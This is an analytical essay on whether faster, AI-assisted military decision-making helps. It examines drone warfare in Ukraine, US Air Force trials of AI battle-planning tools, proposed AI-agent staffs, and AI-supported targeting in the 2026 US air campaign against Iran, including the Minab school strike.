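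Faster strikes have made movement more dangerous, and an attacker has to move more than a defender. A lorry travelling at 30 km an hour takes half an hour to cross a 15 km kill zone. If the enemy needs three hours to respond, the lorry has left before the first shell lands. If the enemy needs five minutes, it has time for six attempts, and the lorry must make the trip again the next day with more ammunition. A further cut in response times on both sides would make that trip more dangerous for each of them, and might therefore make the stalemate harder to break.

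A second explanation gives more weight to fortifications and troop numbers. ISW considers the combination of drones, minefields, artillery and prepared positions the reason that large-scale manoeuvre has become extremely difficult, though still possible. When Russia attacked the Kharkiv region in May 2024, Ukraine was short of troops and the border there was lightly defended despite repeated warnings. Russian forces quickly advanced about 6 km. Ukraine already had Delta and plenty of drones by then, so short response times alone had not held the line. Ukrainian reinforcements then came under relentless Lancet attack, some while still on their transporters.

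The third explanation is that fast strikes do not make an offensive fast. Watling describes how some of Ukraine's more successful units attack. They spend 24 to 48 hours on each of three tasks: surveying the Russian position and the weapons that support it, cutting it off from supplies, and destroying its defences. Then they wait for suitable conditions, ideally including bad weather, which hampers drones more than artillery. In quick succession, they pin the defenders down, suppress them and send in the infantry. Then they dig in. The whole operation takes five to ten days. Two commanders who use and believe in the method roughly estimate losses at 5 to 10 per cent, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed attacks without it.

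If the attackers plan to wait for fog, striking 15 minutes sooner makes little difference. These units still need quick strikes, mainly to stop the defenders from moving. Drones hover over the position, many with no particular target, to keep the defenders where they were when the position was surveyed. The information remains accurate for days, so the attackers have less need to hurry.

Even a successful attack rarely leads to a further advance. The attackers' supplies have to cross open ground, where the defenders target them, and the attack loses momentum while the defenders rebuild their line. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that Russia also lacks the skilled, mobile troops to push through gaps, although it is increasingly able to suppress Ukrainian defences. Around Kupyansk, Russian soldiers who slipped through the line often ended up surrounded.

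The second and third explanations account for more than the first. An army advanced through thin defences despite its opponent's quick strikes. Against strong defences, faster strikes helped attackers only as part of a slow plan. Boyd's claim holds in a limited form, since a side that surprises its opponent can win ground until the opponent understands what has changed. So far neither army has kept surprising the other for long enough to make it collapse.

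Critics of the race for speed also worry that it leaves too little time for reflection. Ukraine's experience partly supports them. Short of soldiers and uncertain of American aid, Ukraine relied more and more on drones because they worked and it could make them itself. Watling argues that this simplified Russia's problem, since Russia could concentrate on hunting drone crews. One Russian unit, the Rubicon Centre, reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in a Ukrainian brigade. Each Ukrainian strike may have been a sensible decision even as the dependence on drones became a weakness.

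Ukrainian drone operators can already see far more targets than they can hit, so detecting the next vehicle in two seconds instead of ten would mostly give them a longer list of targets. Choosing well from that list would help more, as would a greater variety of weapons. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that they use FPV drones very inefficiently because they have too few other weapons.

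## US Air Force trials, 2025: AI and human staffs writing battle plans

American air battle managers, who direct aircraft in flight and assign them to targets, have many more kinds of weapon to choose from than Ukrainian drone units do. To attack one target they may need a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link, and finding a workable combination takes a long time. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of three trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see whether AI could find one faster.

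The Air Force divides commanding a battle into 52 decisions, and each trial dealt with one of them. The Air Force said that in the first trial, AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The second and third trials produced more detailed results.

### Matching weapons to targets

DASH-2 took place in July 2025. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes the set-up from first-hand observation. Six companies, which the Air Force did not want named, and one team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write a tool for "matching effectors". The tool had to rank the weapons that could deal with a given target.

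Battle managers tried the tools in 45-minute simulations of a raid into enemy airspace, often with the programmers sitting next to them. The managers' options included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Several managers found these options challenging, and one said he lacked the training to make full use of them.

The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools on speed, number of options and quality, according to Henley's official Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

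In the best-known result, which Major General Robert Claude shared with reporters, staff using their usual methods produced three courses of action, or candidate plans, in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. But General Claude said that some of the AI plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather, so catching them would take some expertise.

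Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the AI was 400 times faster. This correctly compares the average time per plan, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the software, but the ratio is partly due to the software writing more plans. The wait for a complete set of plans fell by a factor of 120, from 16 minutes to eight seconds.

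Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trials, gave a much lower figure, saying the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. He did not say which interval he had measured. One battle manager remembered the unaided process taking about ten minutes, and a sixteenth of that is about 38 seconds. The figures might differ because Ohlund's includes the time a person takes to read a ranked list and choose, but this is a guess.

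General Claude's warning also seems to conflict with the official account that the software was about as accurate as humans. Both could be right, because people make mistakes too. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and Henley reports that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of those were invalid, the list for a single problem would contain about 90 bad answers. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the bad answers would do little harm if they were near the bottom, but Ohlund did not say where they ranked.

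### Planning a whole action

DASH-3 followed in September 2025, again with seven software teams, and with military operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time the tools had to produce whole courses of action. For example, a bomber might approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and needs for refuelling, intelligence and attacks on air defences.

According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to write their plans, and only 48 per cent of those plans counted as viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

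Ohlund described the tools as "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95 per cent of the time. A 90 per cent saving would leave nearly two minutes, and a literal 90 per cent increase in speed would leave ten. He may have compared the tools with a different human time. The saving is large on any of these readings.

The comparison of 48 with 97 per cent needs more caution because it sets typical human performance against the best tool, and Henley gives no score for the other tools. Henley also does not explain who judged the plans or what made a plan viable.

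Ohlund listed several reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people tasks outside their normal training and put them under stress. In one hour they faced problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real command networks are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the usual systems and data.

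People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapon statistics. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the software did not. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Part of the 97 per cent therefore came from careful human preparation, which people would have to repeat in a war whenever the guidance or data changed.

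DASH-3 also did little to test the weakness that General Claude had described in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added some of its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield.

The trial is good evidence that software can beat people who are working quickly on unfamiliar problems. It does not show how the tools would compare with experienced planners doing work they know. But unfamiliar problems come up in real crises, as the air-defence officers in Rome, New York, found on 11 September 2001. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so current tools could probably score higher. Ohlund said none of the tools in the trial was ready for operational use. One American participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

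### From a draft to an order

In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, so speeding it up can save no more than the time that step takes (Amdahl's law). In a hypothetical hour-long decision where this step takes 16 minutes, cutting it to eight seconds would still leave a decision time of about 44 minutes.

A trial in May 2026 covered more of the work by joining three kinds of tool. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons to that action, and the third added the supporting forces. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later, with the tools, the team could do five or six in about the same time.

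This is one officer's impression, and his team had had a week's practice. Still, a five- or sixfold gain is probably a better guide to what a headquarters would notice than a 400-fold one, because it includes the people using the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later trial in which a member of the Space Force led the crew and researchers again measured the operators' workload.

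The published results do not include approval time. Ohlund explained that air battle managers have no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so they prepare the options "for the general". A team that prepares five or six times as many packages could simply leave more of them waiting for the general's approval.

The general also needs time to compare the options. If checking a plan takes two minutes, again an invented figure, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the DASH-2 staff needed to write three. Checking only the three that the software ranks highest would take six minutes, but the general would never consider the other seven. Staff who wrote a plan themselves can also explain immediately why they rejected the alternatives.

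Published accounts of the trials do not describe an enemy commander free to react to the plans. Research at the Swedish Defence Research Agency shows why this matters. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that decides where to place a battalion's platoons before an enemy advances. The test area has 14 possible positions, so there are 14¹⁰ (about 289 billion) ways to arrange ten platoons.

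The software starts with 256 widely varied arrangements. It simulates the battle for each and estimates losses from US Army tables. Then it creates new arrangements by moving a platoon or combining two of the better arrangements. Each time it adds one to the collection, it discards the worst. This way, it needs to test only about 4,500.

However, the enemy platoons follow fixed routes whatever happens to them, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. The best arrangement is therefore the best against an enemy who never changes plans. A real enemy commander who discovered the arrangement might take another route. The software could also test many enemy plans, but each added plan would multiply the number of battles to simulate.

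### Smaller headquarters

Some analysts want to reorganise the headquarters as well as speed up its work. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, of the Washington research centre CSIS, and Matthew Strohmeyer, of the company Scale AI, argue that American staffs still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time, with separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions that have grown large and slow. They propose replacing these sections with fewer officers supported by AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps on their own. They want American forces to think and act faster than China's.

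Three proposed staff designs combine officers with AI agents. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few officers and has its own agent. The intelligence agent might predict where the enemy will go and pass that prediction directly to the agent that plans artillery fire, while officers check the results. In the Relational Staff, rival groups of agents each write a complete plan within seconds. One group might plan to defend a valley and another to attack first, and the commander chooses between them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team develops a plan with a planning agent, and other agents keep revising it as supplies, losses and enemy movements change.

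Each design could create new delays. The Networked Staff might produce conflicting orders if the links between its agents failed. The Relational Staff relies on a few highly trained people, whom an enemy could overload or kill. In the Adaptive Staff, agents might wait for one more update before recommending anything.

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer collected more than 200 texts, including Chinese military doctrine, on Scale AI's Donovan platform. They had three language models, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, assess how each staff would cope with three Chinese campaigns. Experienced officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people each. The table shows the average scores the models gave.

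| Design | Blockade | Missile and air strikes | Landing | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The overall score for the Adaptive Staff appears to be wrong. Its three scenario scores average 4.23, while the overall scores in the other two rows match their averages. At 4.23, it still comes first, but by about a third of a point instead of half a point.

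A bigger problem is that no headquarters took part. The models rated descriptions of staffs. They rated one description higher by a statistically significant margin, but this does not show that such a staff would perform better. The scoring also left out the existing type of staff, so it cannot support the report's finding that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than traditional ones.

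Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative and ask for several years of experiments, which seems right. They also see a case for the Relational Staff early in a blockade, when an officer's restraint might prevent a wider war. They acknowledge funding from the Pentagon's AI office in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a summary of the study. Strohmeyer's employer makes the platform they used.

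An exercise with real officers gave a less encouraging result. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game about the Pacific at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team could consult Donovan, which ran the language model GPT-4o. They asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed, and it gave them a convincing one that ignored the limits on their resources. Half an hour into play they realised the plan was flawed, but one member still defended it because "The machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

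Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models are not yet reliable enough at calculation, geography or long-term memory to justify reorganising staffs around them. They admit that their evidence is anecdotal. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones calculate far better and might well have detected the shortage. But the team's attachment to the first plan was a human error, and it could become more common as planners trust the models more. Wilcox and Metcalf sensibly advise planners to think about a problem before they ask the software.

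*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a targeting tool built on AI agents and reports continuing concerns about how much power such agents should have and who controls them. As in DASH-2, the tool aims to produce options within seconds, but someone still has to decide whether to attack. Scale AI complains that military experiments "remain small and disconnected" and wants trials that compare AI with existing methods. The company has a commercial interest because it sells such software, but these trials would fill the main gap in the CSIS study.

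### Would China decide faster?

Much of the argument for faster American staffs rests on the fear that China will decide first. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized" warfare, which uses AI in command, information processing and planning as well as in weapons. According to Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Chinese military analysts expect an advantage from combining data, automating parts of command and understanding the battlefield better. They want to act before the opponent can organise a response, which is close to what John Boyd recommended.

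The way China organises command may hinder these ambitions. Jensen and Strohmeyer describe it as rigid and centralised. The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, stands at the top. In most units, a commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and a party committee settles major questions. For about ten years, official Chinese military media have also used the slogan "five incapables" to criticise officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

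All this suggests that junior officers hesitate and wait a long time for authority, but it does not show how long these delays last. Neither Watson nor Jensen and Strohmeyer give a time for any Chinese decision, and China has not fought a large war since 1979. Centralised command can also be quick if the person at the top is available and the question is simple. A centralised army may find automation especially attractive because it could let a headquarters direct more units without giving their officers more freedom. Russian command posts already use drones and radios to direct individual soldiers in Ukraine.

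China could also gain time by slowing the United States down. Jensen and Strohmeyer report that China's doctrine is to paralyse American decision-making with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes. This might badly disrupt a small staff that depends on AI agents, because an attacker could cut the links between agents or feed them false data. The accounts of the DASH trials include no such attack, so staffs may reach the speeds measured in Las Vegas only while their networks work.

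If each side believes the other is faster, both may act too soon. Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which software detects unusual fleet movements and warns of a possible missile deployment. Within minutes, political leaders have a briefing with recommended responses and confidence scores, but nobody is sure what the ships are doing. The leaders fear that they will lose the advantage if they wait and that they could start a war by mistake if they act. Ten more plans in eight seconds would not help them, because they lack information about the fleet.

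## The US air campaign against Iran, 2026: targeting with AI support

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American staffs used AI to prepare and run their part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from Palantir. On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

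### From detection to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The software now does much more, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, and the number has grown since. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals on a single map. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.

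An analyst then checks the label. Once someone selects a target, the software ranks the forces that could attack it by distance, fuel and how soon they could strike. The user picks one, can send the order from the same screen, and then watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by hand.

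People can question the system in ordinary English through a large language model, which during the war was Anthropic's Claude. For example, commanders can ask for a list of radar stations ranked by importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The formal approval process predates the AI software. A former senior defence official described it in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Sensitive targets may need higher approval. The same steps apply whether an analyst or a machine proposed the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on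 what to shoot".

Maven mostly shortens the time spent collecting and passing on information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, they could work about 33 times faster and still spend as long analysing each target. This is the best argument for the system, but it depends on staffs not cutting that analysis time.

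An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that image recognition made targeting ten times as fast and that language models made it another five times as fast. If these gains multiply, staff work that took 50 minutes would take one minute, but the commander would need as long as before to approve the strike.

AI saves more time when nobody has to approve anything. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force cites a general who said that AI had cut the time for sending threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may make a crew turn away unnecessarily, but that is a much less serious mistake than bombing the wrong building.

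### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using the system matched the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

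A hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable even if the comparison is rough. But CSIS does not explain how performance was measured, and an exercise is a poor test of whether targets are correct unless its designers plant errors for the staff to find. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice mistakes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants to extend such tools to ammunition supply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. In its case studies, the main obstacle was access to data rather than the software. Individual units held much of the necessary information in presentation slides and home-made spreadsheets. Information stuck in the wrong system may have led to more than 150 deaths in Minab.

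### A target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's total for the 38-day air campaign was 13,000 (Breaking Defense, *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*), an average of 342 a day. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but each review can take longer than that because many people can review targets at once. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours of work, which about 21 people could do in a day by working round the clock, or 63 people by each working an eight-hour shift.

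Staffs had also done much of the targeting work before the war. The Israeli military says it and the Americans spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The United States had been collecting targets in Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds more in the last weeks before the war. The pace of the first day therefore mostly reflects how fast aircraft and ships could strike targets on a prepared list.

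The Pentagon has published no figure for how long officers spent on a review. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who called the time "exceedingly small" but gave no number. Cooper said AI could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds, but he was talking about sifting data. The Pentagon reported that use of Maven's language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, which shows how much staffs relied on the system but not how carefully they checked its output.

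The number of targets is also a poor measure of success. Cooper told the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, but Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by The Washington Post show that the building had been walled off since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

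28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to a reconstruction by AP (2026), teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to fetch their children. Some families had already left when the missiles hit. Video and fragments pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the US Navy fires and neither Iran nor Israel has.

Several accounts, most based on anonymous officials, explain how a school came to be on a military target list. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the site's history and the law. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises newspaper reports about an analyst's note. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* was among the first to describe the preliminary inquiry. CNN's later reporting on ignored warnings appears in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings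 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| When | What reportedly happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | The building gained a fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field | Just Security |
| 2019 | An analyst noted the change in a tool with no link to the official target database | The Decoder |
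| Over the years | Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its record | The Decoder |
| Before the strikes | Software for developing targets displayed warnings about old intelligence, but analysts could not update everything in time | The New Arab |
| Before the strikes | Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the targets | Cohen |
| Before the strikes | Central Command made coordinates from the outdated record | CNN |

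An agency is supposed to keep each record in the target database up to date. For this record, it was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person who spoke to The Washington Post. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had never been a top priority for the agency, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea. Few people would have had reason to open the file on a minor naval building until the war made the navy important.

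Counts of the dead differ, even among reports that rely on Iranian state media. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives the state media's figure as 168 people, most of them children. Cohen gives it as 168 children and 14 adults, and The Washington Post as at least 175 people. Michigan Public (2026) reports at least 165 deaths, and O'Connor reports 156, including 120 children. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, has made the most careful count. It has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

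The time between the missiles is also unclear. In Just Security's account, the principal moved the children to a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. But a father told The Washington Post, with a government-linked media organisation present, that two more blasts followed within five or ten seconds. If he is right, nobody could have seen the first missile land and stopped the others.

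### An investigation without a published result

By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike, two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). An officer from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation. According to Cohen, the officer submitted his findings in April, and Central Command still held them in July.

Leaders also had not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. An American official told Cohen that the investigation replaced this stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment. A similar assessment in 2025 had contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that American bombing had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the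 head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

Trump first suggested that Iran itself might have hit the school. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that anyone could ever settle the matter. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month.

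A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missile had not strayed from a target on the neighbouring base. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The United States denies responsibility for Lamerd, and neither government cooperated fully with the mission.

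Lawyers disagree about how serious the offence was. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States did not. Just Security agrees, but argues that a war crime requires intent and that commanders would probably escape liability unless somebody had specifically warned them about the building. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. The warnings Cohen describes were about the age of the intelligence and, as far as anyone has reported, none mentioned a school.

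### AI, haste or old records

All the American accounts agree that an old record contributed to the strike on the school. Without that record, the strike would not have happened, with or without AI. Similar errors occurred before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

The evidence for haste is also fairly strong. Two of Cohen's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Three people told The Washington Post that the speed and scale of the operation may have kept older targets from being rechecked. These sources are anonymous, and a Defense Department official told Cohen only that the investigation was continuing.

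If they are right, this was a different kind of time pressure from the one on USS Vincennes. Captain Rogers faced an aircraft that came a nautical mile closer every ten seconds. A building cannot approach or escape, and the United States had chosen the date of the attack. Planners do gain surprise by hitting many targets at once, because ships may otherwise leave port and commanders may hide. But the planners could have left one supposed naval building off the first day's list until someone had checked a recent photograph.

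AI's role is much less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". However, officials have a reason to protect a system they use every day. The former defence official who described the approval process said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

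Just Security suggests how these accounts could fit together. Maven may have taken the old classification from the database and presented it with "a false aura of analytical confidence". The software would then have repeated an error people had made years before, perhaps moving the site up a list that a commander was about to approve. AI could also have prevented the strike, because software is good at the tedious work of comparing database entries with recent satellite images. One surveillance tool did detect the changes to the site, according to The New Arab, but its findings never reached the target database.

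A former Pentagon official blamed policy instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to an office for protecting civilians had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists. But Wes Bryant, who worked there before the cuts, told AP that everybody already knew the list was out of date.

Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post in March. In April, Palantir and the Pentagon declined to tell Pigman how well Maven had performed in the war. Central Command declined to discuss the role of AI while the investigation continued, and the Defense Intelligence Agency referred questions to the Pentagon. Stanley, speaking about AI in general, said that people and machines both make mistakes when they work alone, and that he wants teams in which each checks the other.

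### What a human approval can catch

General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school. If so, the safeguard Cooper describes worked as designed. A lawyer and a commander may both have reviewed the target and found nothing wrong, because the record described a military building.

Extra reviewers help little if they all read the same false record, just as an observer's mistake about the lorry could have passed every level of command. Just Security places the failure in target development, the second of the six phases of American targeting. The commander decides in the fourth. By then, an officer could have discovered the error only by reopening work that others had finished.

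People are also inclined to trust a computer's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers do a simulated flying task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those who had the aid missed problems that it failed to point out. Some also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

People's knowledge of AI affects how much they rely on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Overreliance appeared among people who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course might therefore leave officers more trusting of AI than before, which is an argument for thorough training.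 But the participants were members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

Human checks were reportedly weaker in a real war, when Israel used Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham (2024), in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, quotes Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. They said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of confirmed targets and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

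If the officers' account is accurate, one person could clear 180 names an hour. Checking whether the target was a man would catch some errors but could not show that a man on the list was a civilian. Spending longer on the same information might not have helped much either. The reviewer needed a second source and enough time to consult it.

No comparable testimony has come from American officers in the Iran war. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that human approval "could end up just being a mere formality". Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

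In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a community against the troops who depend on its help. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people.

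*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people supervise machines less closely. It argues that "meaningful human control" assumes that somebody manages each action, which becomes impractical as machines grow more capable. It prefers something like mission command, in which a person sets the purpose and the limits. People would then make their judgements when they have more time. This approach would not have helped in Minab, where the purpose was clear but the description of the building was false.

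Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilians often died because of false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI can make that kind of error faster. If one target in 200 is wrong, a list of 1,000 targets contains five mistakes and a list of 13,000 contains 65. Yet Central Command restricted the interviews about Minab to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, so commanders still ordering strikes could not learn from them. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that by September Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence.

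### Checking targets before the operation

The United States had bombed Iran very differently in June 2025, during Operation Midnight Hammer. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs, each weighing 30,000 pounds (13,600 kg), on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third at Isfahan. The strikes took about 25 minutes.

Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that the operation went well because people had made the important decisions long before. Planners had matched each weapon to its target, and engineers had spent years developing and testing the bomb. The pilots carried out a plan and did not have to make any important judgments in a hurry. Pre-delegation also lets people do the hard thinking while they still have time, but it gives crews discretion to choose, which these crews did not have.

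Oktenli concedes that a few nuclear sites that analysts had watched for years were a much easier problem than thousands of targets, and that no army can plan most of its fighting in detail beforehand. He demands only that every operation keep a point at which someone confirms that the data are current, and that others can inspect this confirmation.

He is less convincing when he blames the compression of targeting "to seconds" for what went wrong in Minab. Nobody has shown that officers approved this target in seconds, and it was probably on a list well before the war. His remedy therefore looks more practical than he suggests, because there was time to use it. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could give each of 1,000 targets a half-hour check in just over three days. If a proper check took four hours, they would need 25 days.

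Mobile missile launchers and other targets that appear during the fighting would still need quick decisions. Advance checks also go out of date, so a target that passed in January would need to be checked again before an attack in June. The Pentagon's software already displayed warnings about old intelligence, but commanders could bypass them. A stricter rule might block a strike on any target with an old record until a named officer had compared the record with a recent image. This would delay some strikes on real military sites, and commanders would have to accept that delay in advance.

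Midnight Hammer also shows that careful preparation does not guarantee the intended result. The Defense Intelligence Agency later assessed that the strikes had done less damage than Trump claimed, and its director lost the White House's favour as a result.

### Allied vetoes

Faster targeting causes a problem for alliances. In a joint operation, a country can usually give its representative a "red card", the right to refuse to join a strike that breaks its national rules. The British used a similar right in 2001, when they could refuse targets for American bombers flying from Diego Garcia.

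To use a red card, the representative has to see the target, the intelligence and the legal reasoning before the attack. Oktenli warns that an AI-supported process could leave no time for this, and that NATO's current standards do not cover how a red card should work at such a pace. One officer working a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes per target at 342 targets a day, and 43 seconds at 1,000. An ally could send more officers, but they would need access to the underlying intelligence, which the United States does not always share.

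Close partners might not consult each other about individual targets. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that the Americans had not discussed or cross-checked the target in Minab with Israel's military before the strike.

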